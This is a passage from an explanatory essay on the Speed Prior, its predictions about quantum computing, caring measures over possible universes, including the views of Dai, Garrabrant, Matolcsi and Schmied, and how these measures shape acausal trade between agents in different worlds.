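He also describes the Speed Prior as a game of chance called GUESS. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, a computer may run for 2ⁱ steps. Further tosses supply the bits of its program, and the step limit halves each time the program reads a new bit. S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

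The definition is based on the rule that all data too slow to compute within time t should have a total prior probability inversely proportional to t. For example, all the strings that take more than a million steps together get roughly a millionth of the measure, however many of them there are.

The formula charges for length twice, which is easy to miss. Length delays the phase in which a program finishes, and it also lowers the program's weight within that phase. The 20-bit program with 1,024 steps first contributes in phase 30, where it adds 2⁻³⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰. Later phases add half as much, then a quarter, and so on, which only doubles the total. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that in general a program contributes about

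2⁻²ᴸ / t.

In December 2000, soon after Schmidhuber's paper appeared, Wei Dai noticed that the Speed Prior penalizes random strings twice. A random string of n bits has no program much shorter than n bits, so its probability is about 2⁻ⁿ under simplicity weighting but 2⁻²ⁿ under the Speed Prior. Dai could see why someone might prefer strings that are fast to compute, but not why random strings should lose so much extra weight. He suspected that this extra penalty led to one of Schmidhuber's boldest predictions, that everything that looks random in nature, such as when a neutron decays, comes from a short and fast pseudo-random number generator.

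Schmidhuber replied that the other measures also give a vanishing probability to any truly random universe, and that the Speed Prior only adds that the generator must be fast. Dai (2000), in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, answered that each random universe has a tiny probability but there are very many of them. If each bit divides the weight by 2, the two effects cancel, and a program that reads random bits gets slightly more weight than one with a generator because it is a little shorter. If each bit divides the weight by 4, all the possible sequences of 1,000 coin tosses together have only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the weight, and the program with a generator gets far more. Dai thought this led to the absurd result that the whole history of the universe could in theory be computed from the information in a single tea leaf.

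The variant that Filan and colleagues introduced charges for length only once. It gives a program the weight

m(p) = 2⁻ᴸ / t,

so the 20-bit program gets 2⁻³⁰. From here on, speed weighting means this form. The cost of a program in bits is its length plus log₂ of its running time. Random bits cost a factor of 2 each, as Dai wanted, so the case for a hidden generator behind neutron decay disappears.

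The variant keeps the 1/n property. If no program can compute a string within t steps, every program for it has a weight below 2⁻ᴸ/t. The values of 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1, so all such strings together have a weight of at most 1/t. Filan and colleagues also showed that if a reasonably fast program generates a sequence without randomness, the number of errors made by a predictor using the variant grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. They proved a weaker guarantee for random sequences whose probabilities are quick to estimate. Whether the original Speed Prior has such a guarantee was an open question when they wrote.

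A computer can calculate both versions, so they avoid one of the weaknesses that Finney saw in the universal distribution. But neither calculation is practical, because the known method takes exponential time for the original and doubly exponential time for the variant. Filan and colleagues proved that no method can calculate either version in polynomial time.

### How large the penalty is

Doubling the running time halves a computation's weight, the same penalty as one extra bit of description. Suppose the time needed to compute a universe up to some moment is proportional to its age. An observer who lives 6 billion years after the Big Bang then has an advantage of 1.1 bits, or a factor of about 2.2, over one who lives at 13 billion years. A pointer two bits shorter would more than make up for the later observer's disadvantage.

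The size of the universe matters more, but still not much. If computing 3 × 10²² stars takes 3 × 10²² times as long as computing one, the longer running time adds 75 bits. Hutter's pointer already needed 75 bits to pick out the Sun, so the stars add about 150 bits in total for an observer in a universe of this size. Hutter guesses that the laws of physics take about 16,000 bits.

Schmidhuber uses the same penalty to forecast how long the universe will last. He estimates that the probability of it lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that it lasts 1,024 times longer is below one in a thousand. He makes an exception for a universe whose early states are much harder to compute than its later ones. An infinite future has measure zero.

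The penalty becomes enormous when a computation needs exponentially many steps. Kaarel's search for a Boltzmann brain has to go through something like 2ᴺ random fluctuations, where N is about 10²⁶. Under this weighting, its running time adds a penalty of about 10²⁶ bits, so the Boltzmann brain has practically no weight.

Unlike dividing a universe's measure among its moments, speed weighting also protects an agent that counts lives or paperclips one by one. A program that creates 3^^^3 people has to run for at least 3^^^3 steps, and its weight falls by at least that factor. A stranger therefore gains nothing by promising more people, because the number of people multiplied by the weight can't exceed 2⁻ᴸ. The sum over all possible sizes may still be infinite. In GUESS, a running time twice as long is half as likely, so the expected running time is infinite. An agent that values every life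 separately, in a universe that keeps producing them, faces the same kind of series, which diverges, though far more slowly than under simplicity weighting.

### Why large quantum computers should fail

A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. To describe n qubits exactly, a classical computer generally must track 2ⁿ numbers, one for each string of n zeros and ones. Each extra qubit doubles the work, so it roughly halves the world's weight, a reduction of one bit. Ten qubits reduce the weight by about 10 bits, which hardly matters, but a thousand reduce it by about 1,000 bits, a factor of about 10³⁰¹.

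Schmidhuber (2003) therefore predicted in *The New AI* that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would need exponentially growing resources. In the Serious Science lecture, he says that some special kinds of quantum computing, including machines that simulate other quantum systems, might work well, but he expects trouble for the general-purpose machines that people hope to use for breaking codes.

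The argument compares a universe that runs quantum physics in full with one that takes a shortcut. Suppose 300 extra bits of program are enough to make large quantum computations go wrong while leaving the rest of physics as we find it. Simplicity weighting penalizes the universe with the shortcut for those extra bits. Speed weighting also counts running time, and the shortcut saves 1,000 bits of it whenever somebody builds a machine with a thousand qubits, which gives that universe a net advantage of 700 bits.

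Nobody knows whether such a shortcut exists. Ordinary matter also consists of quantum particles, and simulating all of them exactly could take about as many bits as there are particles. A universe that is quick to compute must use approximations nearly everywhere, and they must be good enough that no physicist has noticed them. If somebody found a fast classical method for simulating any quantum system, both the penalty and the prediction would disappear.

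A possible solution is to count observers. In the many-worlds interpretation, a classical computer that simulates a quantum universe computes all of its branches. The extra computing time then produces extra observers, so the time per observer may be modest, depending on how many branches contain observers.

Dai raised a more basic objection in December 2000. Speed weighting needs a reference computer, and a quantum computer can run some programs exponentially faster than a classical one. If the reference computer is quantum, simulating a world with working quantum computers takes almost no extra time. He also imagined a computer that copies itself whenever its program reads a new bit, with one copy reading 0 and the other reading 1. A speed prior based on this machine would still satisfy Schmidhuber's rule about time, but it would not imply that apparent randomness comes from a pseudorandom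 generator. Schmidhuber replied that quantum physics doesn't require any machine more powerful than the ones in his paper, and that endless copying leads to uncountable sets, which aren't needed to explain the world.

According to this reply, a classical computer is the simpler assumption, but the weights still depend on which computer is assumed. Under simplicity weighting, changing the computer changes the weights only by a bounded factor. Under speed weighting, it can also change running times, and the difference in running time between a classical and a quantum computer may grow without limit as the computation gets bigger.

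### Two ways to crack a bank's key

In January 2002, Dai applied the two measures to a financial decision. Finney quotes the example in *Re: my current position* (2002). An agent can earn $4 million by cracking a bank's encryption key. To do so, it can build a quantum computer for $2 million or a classical one for $3 million.

An agent that uses simplicity weighting expects both machines to work, so it builds the quantum computer, which would make a profit of $2 million compared with $1 million for the classical one. An agent that uses speed weighting expects the quantum computer to fail and lose $2 million, so it builds the classical one. If the classical machine is certain to work, the quantum computer is the better choice only when the worlds in which it works have more than three quarters of the measure.

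Finney asked whether this was simply an empirical question, since one could build a small quantum computer and see whether it worked. Dai replied that even the decision to run the test depends on the measure. Suppose quantum computers work in worlds with 90% of the measure. Without a test, the agent builds the quantum computer and makes $1.6 million on average. With a reliable test, it can build the quantum computer where the test succeeds and the classical one where it fails, for an average of $1.9 million, so the test is worth up to $300,000. If the worlds with working quantum computers hold only a billionth of the measure, the same test is worth a tenth of a cent, so the agent doesn't run it.

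Dai concluded that an agent with speed weighting would keep acting as if quantum computing were impossible, even after seeing somebody else's quantum computer work. Some of the instances that have this experience are in slow universes where the machine works, and others are in fast universes where it fails and the agent has hallucinated its success. If the hallucination takes 100 extra bits to describe, while the running time of a working machine carries a penalty of 1,000 bits, the hallucinating instances have 2⁹⁰⁰ times the weight. The agent's best policy after seeing the machine work is therefore to build the classical computer, even though this wastes money wherever the machine was real.

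In Dai's version, the agent may know that both kinds of universe exist, and it acts this way because it cares very little about the slow ones. In Schmidhuber's version, as Dai understood it, the agent would do the same thing because it believed it had probably hallucinated.

A hallucination stops being the more probable explanation once describing it takes more bits than the penalty for a working machine's running time. Suppose the machine solves puzzles whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and the agent checks each answer as part of its own decision procedure. The right answers then have to be in the agent's input, so a fast universe that only makes the agent feel convinced isn't enough. If each answer is 100 bits long and there is no quicker way to produce it, writing the answers into the program adds 100 bits per answer. Ten answers add 1,000 bits, which equals the penalty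 for simulating the thousand qubits. With more answers than that, even an agent with speed weighting should act as if somebody or something is really doing the computation. It might still expect the next, larger machine to fail, since every additional qubit adds another bit to the penalty.

Cracking keys is weaker evidence, because a classical computer can do it too. By the usual estimate, breaking a 2,048-bit key for RSA, a common encryption method, takes about 2¹¹² classical steps. A universe run on a classical computer could compute the result this way instead of simulating the quantum computer. The penalty would be about 112 bits, plus the code for the method, which is far less than the penalty for simulating all the qubits in a quantum computer large enough to break the key.

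### Quantum computers in 2026

Single qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into a logical qubit, whose errors the machine can detect and, ideally, correct. Published counts of logical qubits include both those with error correction and those with only error detection. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a machine that the company Infleqtion ran with 30 logical qubits made from 80 atoms, using a code that could detect errors but not correct them.

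Quantum error correction has also improved quickly. Quantinuum uses a code that comes in several sizes, and *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (Ivezic 2026) reports that each step up in size cut logical errors about twelvefold on average on the company's Helios processor. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes 2026) gives the resulting failure rate as 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, a record low. Speed is now the main constraint.

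Researchers have begun to run whole algorithms on such qubits. Perlin, He and colleagues ran two small ones on Quantinuum's machines (*Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms*, 2026). The largest run used 12 logical qubits and 97 physical ones, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The team did not claim to have shown that the computation as a whole was fault-tolerant.

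IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had run computations on logical circuits that the leading classical simulation methods could not reproduce, and that there were grounds for trusting the results. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a run on 70 logical qubits that no supercomputer could check in any reasonable time.

These results count against Schmidhuber's forecast, though less than they seem to. If large quantum computations were bound to go wrong, one might expect errors that no amount of error correction could remove, but so far errors have fallen as the codes have grown. However, the standard operations for detecting and correcting errors belong to a class that a classical computer can simulate quickly, no matter how many qubits there are. A universe that ran on a classical computer could therefore have excellent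 error correction and still fail at quantum computations that are hard to simulate classically.

The hard computations are still fairly small by the standards of speed weighting. Simulating twelve logical qubits by brute force requires 4,096 numbers, which any laptop can handle, and thirty require about a billion. Seventy require about 10²¹, which adds a penalty of roughly 70 bits, plus a few more for the number of operations. A classical universe could simulate the 70-qubit run this way and keep nearly all its advantage over one that simulates every particle exactly. It could also use an imitation that takes less computation, which would only have to pass whatever indirect tests the researchers used, because nobody can directly compare the run's output with the right answer.

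A machine with thousands of logical qubits would be a much better test, especially if it solved problems with easily checked answers and no known classical shortcut. Repeated success would be very hard to explain if our universe were computed on a classical computer in a way that saves computing time. Success would not refute speed weighting, because someone could switch to a quantum reference computer and keep the penalty for running time. An agent that weights universes by how much it cares about them would also have no reason to change its weights, as Dai told Finney.

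## Treating the measure as a matter of what the agent cares about

The idea behind Dai's bank example came from an exchange with Finney a month earlier. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagines that only two universes are possible, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with a measure of 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment at time T, which gives the result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before T, someone in each universe offers you a bet at even odds. If you take it, you gain $10 in A and lose $10 in B.

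The usual answer is to take the bet, which has a weighted value of 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. Dai objected that this assumes you care about universes in proportion to their measure. If you care only about what happens in B, you should refuse. He thought you could rationally refuse even if B had a measure of zero, because B would still exist as an abstract possibility that you might care about. He therefore wondered why people on the everything-list argued about whether the Speed Prior or some other distribution was the real one.

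Finney replied that a measure determines what people should expect to experience, so it is more than a number attached to a universe. Without that link, he thought, a theory that all universes exist couldn't explain anything we observe. He compared Dai's bettor to someone in a single universe who has a 90% chance of one outcome and prepares only for the other. Such a person may be rational in a sense but will usually do badly.

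Dai thought the two cases were different. In a single universe, evolution tends to remove people who prepare only for unlikely outcomes. If universes A and B both exist, people who care only about B do very well in B, while people who care mainly about A do badly there but succeed in A. Pointing out that most people act as if the real measure matters doesn't help, because "most" already weights people by their measure.

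Finney answered that each of us is more likely to find ourselves in a high-measure world, since that is what measure means. He imagined two simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants. He argued that labelling one 0.9 and the other 0.1 makes no difference to the people inside, but if we run one nine times as often, they are plausibly more likely to experience that one. Dai replied that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and that he saw no obvious reason why they should care nine times as much about a world because it was run nine times as often.

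Dai and Finney also disagreed about what a utility function should cover. Dai thought it should cover all of external reality. If only experiences counted, he argued, everyone would spend their time rerunning simulations of their favourite ones. People write wills and set up foundations even though they will never see the effects. Finney wasn't willing to rule out endless happy simulations as the best course of action. His argument is strongest for an agent that cares about its own future experiences. An updateless agent adds up effects in all universes, including those it will never see, so it needs a separate reason to weight them by how likely it is to experience them.

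Dai ended by proposing that all possible universes exist and that there is no objective measure. In this proposal, an agent's utility function specifies how much the agent cares about each universe, and the choice of how much to care is "arbitrary and subjective". These weights form a caring measure.

An agent's bets don't reveal whether it has a caring measure or believes in an objective one, because its choices depend only on the product of each world's weight and the utility of what happens there. Suppose one agent gives worlds A and B weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values a dollar at 1 in both. Another gives each world a weight of 0.5 but values a dollar at 1.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The products are 0.9 and 0.1 for both agents, so they take the same bets. They differ only in what could show their weights to be wrong.

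### Four accounts of probability

Dai returned to the subject in 2009 in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a LessWrong post about what the weights on possible worlds might mean. On the mainstream view, one world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Dai finds it arbitrary that this world is real rather than another. If only one world is real, we would also be very lucky to exist, because most possible worlds contain no life.

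One view is that all possible worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in. But before observing anything, we have no reason to think we are in one world rather than another, and infinitely many worlds can't all have the same positive weight. Another view is that some worlds are more real than others because they have more "reality fluid". People who hold this view have to explain why those worlds have more of it and how we could know this before observing anything. The last view, called the caring measure, is that all worlds are real and the weights represent how much we care about each.

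Dai thinks that arbitrariness is the main problem for all four. The starting weights should represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. For example, if they come from the universal distribution, someone could work out from them which universal computer we had used. Saying that evolution put useful information into our genes doesn't remove the problem, because we can trust evolution only to the extent that it resembles learning from evidence, and then it would need starting weights too.

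Arbitrariness is less of a problem if the measure reflects what an agent cares about, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai leaned towards this account for that reason, and because it fits well with updateless decision theory. He also saw that the account adds another hard problem about values, one that nobody may ever solve. He was still undecided in 2014.

### Caring more about simple worlds

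Scott Garrabrant proposed a specific caring measure in a dialogue he posted that year. He believes that all mathematical structures are on an equal footing and that existence has no meaning beyond this. In the dialogue, one speaker hears about a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, where a civilisation has evolved and is now in danger. The speaker hopes the creatures will survive, and keeps hoping after learning that nobody will run the simulation any further, because the rules already determine what happens. After learning that the rules take millions of bits to describe, the speaker still hopes they survive, but much less.

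Garrabrant cares about universes in proportion to their simplicity, so he makes the same choices as someone who believes that simple universes have more reality fluid. He prepares for orderly events because his actions matter more in the worlds where those events happen, and he sees no clear difference between this and expecting them. One objection is that if simple worlds don't exist more than others, it is a remarkable coincidence that ours looks simple. Garrabrant replies that calling this unlikely already assumes some measure over worlds.

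Garrabrant's weights look unfair because they make people about a million times as important if their universe takes 20 fewer bits to describe. He answers that we can't compare two infinite collections of universes by counting, since we can match each universe in one collection with a million in the other, or do the reverse. So we need some measure even to say what equal treatment would be.

Garrabrant therefore gives equal weight to every infinite string of bits that a universal computer could read as its input. As in Hutter's argument, more strings begin with a short program than with a long one, so equal weighting of strings gives universes the same weights as simplicity weighting. The choice of computer is still arbitrary, but he can treat it as part of his values.

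In *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, Benya (2014) doubts that people's concern for complicated worlds falls as quickly as Garrabrant's weights imply. Suppose a voice from nowhere tells everyone on Earth that all mathematically possible worlds exist and that there is no measure over them. One could plan to act as if existence mattered until such an event happened, and only then assume that all worlds exist equally. If adding the voice to a simple universe takes 200 bits, then under Garrabrant's weights whatever follows the announcement matters about 10⁶⁰ times less than events in the universe without it. The plan is therefore worthless for anyone who is sure that Garrabrant is right.

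Yet the plan seems sensible to Benya, who concludes that a world with one very odd event still matters a good deal. Benya also isn't certain that existence is meaningless. If it has a meaning, the difference between really being alive and not being alive could matter far more than the difference between a simple world and one with a single odd event.

In a comment on Benya's post, Dai suggested why simplicity weighting might look reasonable even to people with other values. A brain contains a finite amount of information, so nobody can distribute their care too differently from the universal distribution. Finney's dominance argument implies that if a person's caring weights take K bits to describe, the universal distribution gives every world at least roughly 2⁻ᴷ of the weight that the person gives it. This guarantee is weak when K is large: with a million bits, the two weights for a world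 could still differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Dai also warned that an agent using the universal distribution might have the wrong values, and that the distribution might be a distraction from the right answer.

### Many distributions of care

Matolcsi agrees with Garrabrant that the weights express what we care about, but he doesn't see why simplicity alone should determine them. His alternative, Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC), uses many distributions and caps the contribution of each, which keeps his total utility bounded. One distribution might cover every place and time in our universe, with the weight of later moments falling by 1% per billion years. Another might rank all possible universes by how dramatic they are, giving half its weight to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on.

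*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* assigns only about 0.1% of its author's care to mathematical simplicity. Most of the rest goes to distributions he calls mystical, some of which favour the worst worlds, or the worlds where truth is easiest to find. He imagines a burning bush announcing that our world is the most just of all and full of miracles, then giving an excellent explanation of why evil exists. He thinks it would be cheating to walk away because one had already decided to care only about simple worlds.

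Matolcsi sees many signs of simple laws and uses them as a blackjack player uses the cards, without changing his weights. In a discussion of *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he compares this to a policy of getting a sword only if you have seen many dragons, which is good both for worlds full of dragons and for worlds without them.

He estimates how much of his influence still goes to the mystical distributions. In the most dramatic world, there would be no reason for all objects to fall with the same acceleration, and dragons might defy gravity. Since he sees nothing like that, he could affect such worlds only indirectly, for example if a deity in the most dramatic world raises its heirs in worlds that seem to follow simple laws. But a deity who cared about drama could equally well have chosen beautiful worlds, or worlds with some other feature.

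Matolcsi therefore gives a weight of only 0.1% to the idea that a simple-looking world is the best place from which to influence dramatic ones. He divides this by four because the explanation seems contrived, and does the same for the other mystical distributions. His influence then has two parts:

- on the simple worlds he cares about directly: 0.1%
- on all the others: 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4, or about 0.025%

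The others therefore receive 0.025 out of 0.125, or 20% of his influence. The 0.1% figure hardly affects this result because it appears in both parts. If he used 1% in both, the answer would still be about 20%.

If the world is what it seems, he lives at a crucial time and can do much more good than a 13th-century peasant or a digital mind in the Andromeda galaxy a trillion years from now. If a deity is going to pull people out of the world, it is unclear whether he is any better placed than they are, so he then lowers the mystical share to 10%. He lowers it again to 1% because he has so little idea what would help the mystical worlds. All these numbers are his rough guesses.

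The result depends heavily on using the same 0.1% twice. When a reader asked why the two figures should be related, Matolcsi answered that both reflect how odd it is to give special value to mathematically simple physics. His answer is a guess about what unknown beings value. If 10% of the care for mystical worlds could be served from simple-looking ones, and we again divided by four, the indirect part would rise to about 2.5%, which is 25 times his direct influence on simple worlds, or 96% of the total. Even if we then applied later reductions in the same proportion as his, about half of his influence would still be on mystical worlds.

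Since he puts the mystical share at 1%, Matolcsi changes his behaviour only slightly. He can't tell what an unknown deity would want, so he thinks the best he can do for these worlds is to become wiser and more virtuous, for example by calling his grandparents a little more often. For existing religions, he starts from the 20% and divides by 100, because a God who sends prophets but otherwise stays hidden is a very specific idea. He divides by five because his influence over the distant future matters less under most religions, and by three because they leave out much of what he values. This leaves about 1 part in 10,000. The promise of an infinite reward doesn't increase a religion's share, because OSAC limits what each distribution can contribute.

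OSAC can also include separate distributions for rival theories. Suppose two theories seem equally good, and both imply a million worlds, each with a different value of some physical constant. On theory A, all of them can support life. On theory B, only one can, without specifying which. Someone who counts inhabited worlds would treat B as a million times less likely than A once they noticed they were alive.

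Matolcsi gives most of his weight to the inhabited worlds of theories A and B taken together, but he also cares about how good the average inhabited world is if B is true. With ten parts of weight on the combined group, one on A's inhabited worlds and one on B's, his choices affect B almost entirely through the last part, so B receives about one twelfth (8.3%) of his influence. If B had correctly specified the value of the constant in advance, it would receive nearly all of his influence, because everyone sees that value if B is true, but only one in a million people do if A is true.

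### A proposal to do without a measure

In August 2026, Elias Schmied argued in the LessWrong post *PSA* that the debate between objective and caring measures overlooks a third option. Schmied thinks simplicity weighting leads to very strange conclusions and depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer. A caring measure seems unmotivated to him because he thinks probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on what we want.

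Schmied suggests simply adding everything up, which he calls the measureless approach. To predict what we will observe next, we would add up the infinitely many occurrences of each possible next observation across all the computations that lead to what we have observed so far, then divide each sum by the total to get probabilities. To evaluate an action, we would add up everything we care about across all possible realities. Schmied says the details of this approach are still to be determined.

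The calculation needs a number system in which infinity plus one is greater than infinity, such as Ord's hyperreals. In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, Schmied thinks it was a mistake to use an idea of infinity in which adding one makes no difference, but he doesn't commit himself to the hyperreals.

As with the umbrella, the answer depends on the order in which we add the terms. If red and green observations both occur infinitely often, we can list them all in an order that gives red a probability of one half, or in another that gives it two thirds.

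A reader gave a more worrying example, which compares two series of values:

1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, ...

−1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, ...

After an even number of terms, both sums are zero. After an odd number, the upper series has a positive sum that keeps growing, and the lower series has the negative of that sum. The hyperreal method uses a rule to determine whether the odd or the even positions decide the comparison. The two series are equally good if the even positions decide, and the upper one is infinitely better if the odd positions do. Putting a zero at the start of each series swaps these results, even though a zero adds no value. Schmied accepts that order matters and regards this as a natural consequence of giving up the usual way of comparing infinite collections.

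Schmied hopes the approach might recover some form of simplicity weighting, since simple worlds may occur more often among all possible computations. Adding everything up does not achieve this by itself, but it would with an additional rule about order. A reader pointed to a result in a textbook by Hutter that gets simplicity weighting without hyperreals, by giving equal weight to all inputs of exactly L bits and then letting L grow without limit.

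Schmied objected that taking a limit in length already brings length into the weighting. Another reader replied that one could choose every instruction of an infinitely long program at random, without taking a limit. Schmied thought this was a good counterargument. But a rule for choosing infinite programs at random is itself a measure, the one that Garrabrant used. If we listed each distinct universe only once instead, short programs would lose the advantage they get from appearing many times. So the order or the random rule now determines the weights, as the measure did before.

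Schmied acknowledges that recovering simplicity weighting might bring back some of its problems, possibly including the obelisk race. He also concedes that his approach doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains.

### What could count as a mistake

If the only measure is how much an agent cares about each universe, then whether simple universes outweigh our own depends on whose measure we use. Two agents who care most about different universes can both be right about what dominates their decisions. But what dominates also depends on how much difference a choice makes in each universe, which is a question of fact. This is why Matolcsi can give simple universes very little weight and still act mainly for their sake.

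A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why we shouldn't then care only about worlds in which everything goes our way. Dai answered that we don't in fact distribute our care that way. If you came to believe that all possible worlds were real, and cared only about the ones where you won the lottery, you would spend all your money on tickets. You would lose in nearly every ordinary world, but being poor there wouldn't matter to you. Dai suggested that if you wouldn't buy the tickets, perhaps you already care more about simple worlds. The reader thought this was a good point.

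By this test, someone can be wrong about their own caring measure, because they may claim weights that they would never act on. But people with many different measures would be willing to ignore lottery tickets. Their willingness shows only that they care about worlds where luck follows the usual odds, not that their care for a world halves with each extra bit needed to describe it.

In the discussion of Benya's post, kokotajlod made a more serious objection. Someone might believe that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. In a large enough multiverse, infinitely many copies of this person live in solar systems with such a teapot, so the person could defend the belief by claiming to care mostly about those copies. Garrabrant agreed that there is no objective difference between that defence and his own. He compared his position to morality, saying that from his point of view simple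 worlds really do matter more, just as killing really is bad.

kokotajlod then imagined that physicists disagreed about which simplicity weighting to use, and that their weightings gave different predictions for an experiment at a large collider. With caring measures, this would be an ethical disagreement, and the experiment couldn't settle it. The side whose prediction failed could say that they must be in one of the more complex worlds and had never predicted otherwise. This is a real cost for anyone who wants the measure to explain why science works. A caring measure can always be made to agree with ordinary expectations, so that agreement is not evidence for it.

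Garrabrant also said that if someone proved there was an objective measure and that he should value worlds by it, he would use it in place of his own measure. He wouldn't combine the two, because that would count simplicity twice. So he uses his own weights because he thinks no fact determines the right ones.

Even if no fact makes one measure correct, an agent can make mistakes. It may miscalculate what a program does, or overlook worlds where its choice has large effects. Its weights may add up to infinity, or it may abandon them at the wrong moment. For example, an agent that decides to care only about the world it sees refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and so does worse by its original weights.

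It is harder to say when the starting weights are mistaken. Matolcsi treats his as guesses about what he would care about after a long period of thought, discussion and experience, so he might be wrong about them just as people can be wrong about their other values. His main worry is that he could adjust the weights until each puzzle has the answer he wanted.

One of Matolcsi's examples shows how easily this could happen. Suppose that humanity could fill the stars with fairly good lives while another civilisation fills its part of the multiverse with suffering. If one of our distributions covers only living beings, adding our good lives lowers the share of suffering in it. Even someone who cares only about reducing suffering would then have a reason to settle the stars, although this wouldn't help any of the victims. Matolcsi finds this the weirdest conclusion of OSAC. He thinks it would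 be reasonable to avoid it by giving no weight to distributions limited to living beings, but he gives them some himself.

He would like other people to apply OSAC to puzzles he hasn't discussed, to see whether they reach similar conclusions. That would test whether the framework does more than repeat each person's intuitions, but people who agreed could still share the same mistake. Dai argues in a comment on Benya's post that humans don't have utility functions built into their brains, so we first need to understand what it means for us to have certain values, or for certain values to be the ones we should have.

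## How each measure changes which distant agents are worth trading with

In an acausal trade, an agent's measure determines how much it cares about what its partner does for it in the partner's world, and the partner's measure determines how much the partner cares about what the agent does in return. Both sides must come out ahead, so an agent can't choose a partner just by finding the world to which its own measure gives the most weight.

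### Three worlds

The three worlds in this table are invented for illustration. O is our own world, S is simpler but slower to compute, and F is more complicated but faster. The last three columns give each world's weight relative to O.

| World | Program length | Running time | Simplicity weighting | Speed weighting | Equal caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 500 bits | 2⁴⁰⁰ steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
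| S | 450 bits | 2⁵⁰⁰ steps | 2⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 1 |
| F | 520 bits | 2³⁰⁰ steps | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁸⁰ | 1 |

Under simplicity weighting, S outweighs O by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, because its program is 50 bits shorter. F has about a millionth of O's weight. Speed weighting adds the logarithm of the running time to the program length, which gives 900 bits for O, 950 for S and 820 for F. F then outweighs O by 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, and O outweighs S by 2⁵⁰. Someone with a caring measure might give each world a third of the weight.

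Real worlds might need far longer programs, but only the differences in length affect these ratios.

### When both sides gain

Suppose an agent in O spends a share a of its world's resources on the values of an agent in S, and the agent in S spends a share b of its own world's resources on the values of the agent in O. An agent that gives up all of its world's resources loses 1 unit, before weighting. The agent in S gains v units for each unit the agent in O gives up, and the agent in O gains v′ units for each unit the agent in S gives up.

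The agent in O gives the two worlds weights m_O and m_S, and the agent in S gives them n_O and n_S. Each favour happens in the giver's world, so the recipient weights it by how much that world counts. The agent in O therefore gains if

v′ × m_S × b > m_O × a,

and the agent in S gains if

v × n_O × a > n_S × b.

The first condition says that b/a must be more than m_O / (m_S × v′). The second says that b/a must be less than v × n_O / n_S. Some ratio satisfies both only if the lower limit is below the upper one, which means that

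v × v′ > (m_O × n_S) / (m_S × n_O).

The left side, v × v′, measures how efficiently the agents can serve each other. The right side is how much more the agent in O cares about O than about S, multiplied by how much more the agent in S cares about S than about O. If each cares ten times as much about its own world as about the other, v × v′ must be more than 100.

An agent that cares only about its own world can't take part. An agent that updates on seeing O can't either, because its m_S is then zero.

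### Where the gains come from

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in which v and v′ are both large. Someone who wants only to reduce suffering lives where little suffering is left. They can increase their own utility by 1, or benefit agents elsewhere with other values by 100, for instance by creating a happy society that produces art and science. An art lover lives in another world. Her world has plenty of art but also many suffering creatures, whom she could help while giving up little of what she values. If she too can provide a benefit of 100 by forgoing 1, v and v′ are both 100, and their product is 10,000.

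In this example the gains come from diminishing returns. *Universes can specialize*, a LessWrong post, puts more weight on differences between universes. One universe may be good at producing diamonds and another at widgets, while the people who want diamonds live in the second. Everybody would then do better if each universe produced what it was best at. When asked about this, Emery Cooper expected a lot of specialisation between universes with different laws of physics, but also thought that goods satisfying several sets of values at once would be important.

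A reader objected that diamonds made in another universe can't be shipped here. The post's reply is that the trade works only for people who care what other universes contain. It also works only if the agents have different values, since agents who all want the same things have nothing to exchange.

### What a shared measure does

If both agents use the same measure, the weights on the right side of the trade condition cancel, so the trade is worthwhile whenever v × v′ is more than 1. Two agents that use simplicity weighting therefore gain from the same kinds of trade as two that use speed weighting, and the measure determines only the rate of exchange.

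The forest-lover described earlier refused a unit-for-unit trade because its own universe had ten times the measure of its partner's. It should accept if the music-lover gives up ten units for each unit the forest-lover gives up. Each agent then loses 10 weighted units and gains 50.

The terms of trade are far more extreme between O and S. If both agents use simplicity weighting and v and v′ are both 5, the agent in S would give at most 5 × 2⁻⁵⁰ of its own resources, or about one part in 200 trillion, for all the resources of O. The agent in O would accept as little as a twenty-fifth of that.

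If they settle on 2⁻⁵⁰, the agent in O gives up its whole world and receives five times that world's value in S, a net gain of four times what it had. The agent in S gains the same weighted amount, but this adds only about four parts in 10¹⁵ to what it already had. If working out what the agent in O wants would use up more than this gain, the agent in S should ignore the offer. A high-measure partner therefore gives little in return and may have no reason to trade.

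Speed weighting reverses these roles. The agent in O is now richer than the agent in S, and S has almost nothing that the agent in O would want to buy. The rich partner for the agent in O is the agent in F. If the gains per unit are again 5, the agent in F would give at most about one part in 10²³ of F's resources for everything in O.

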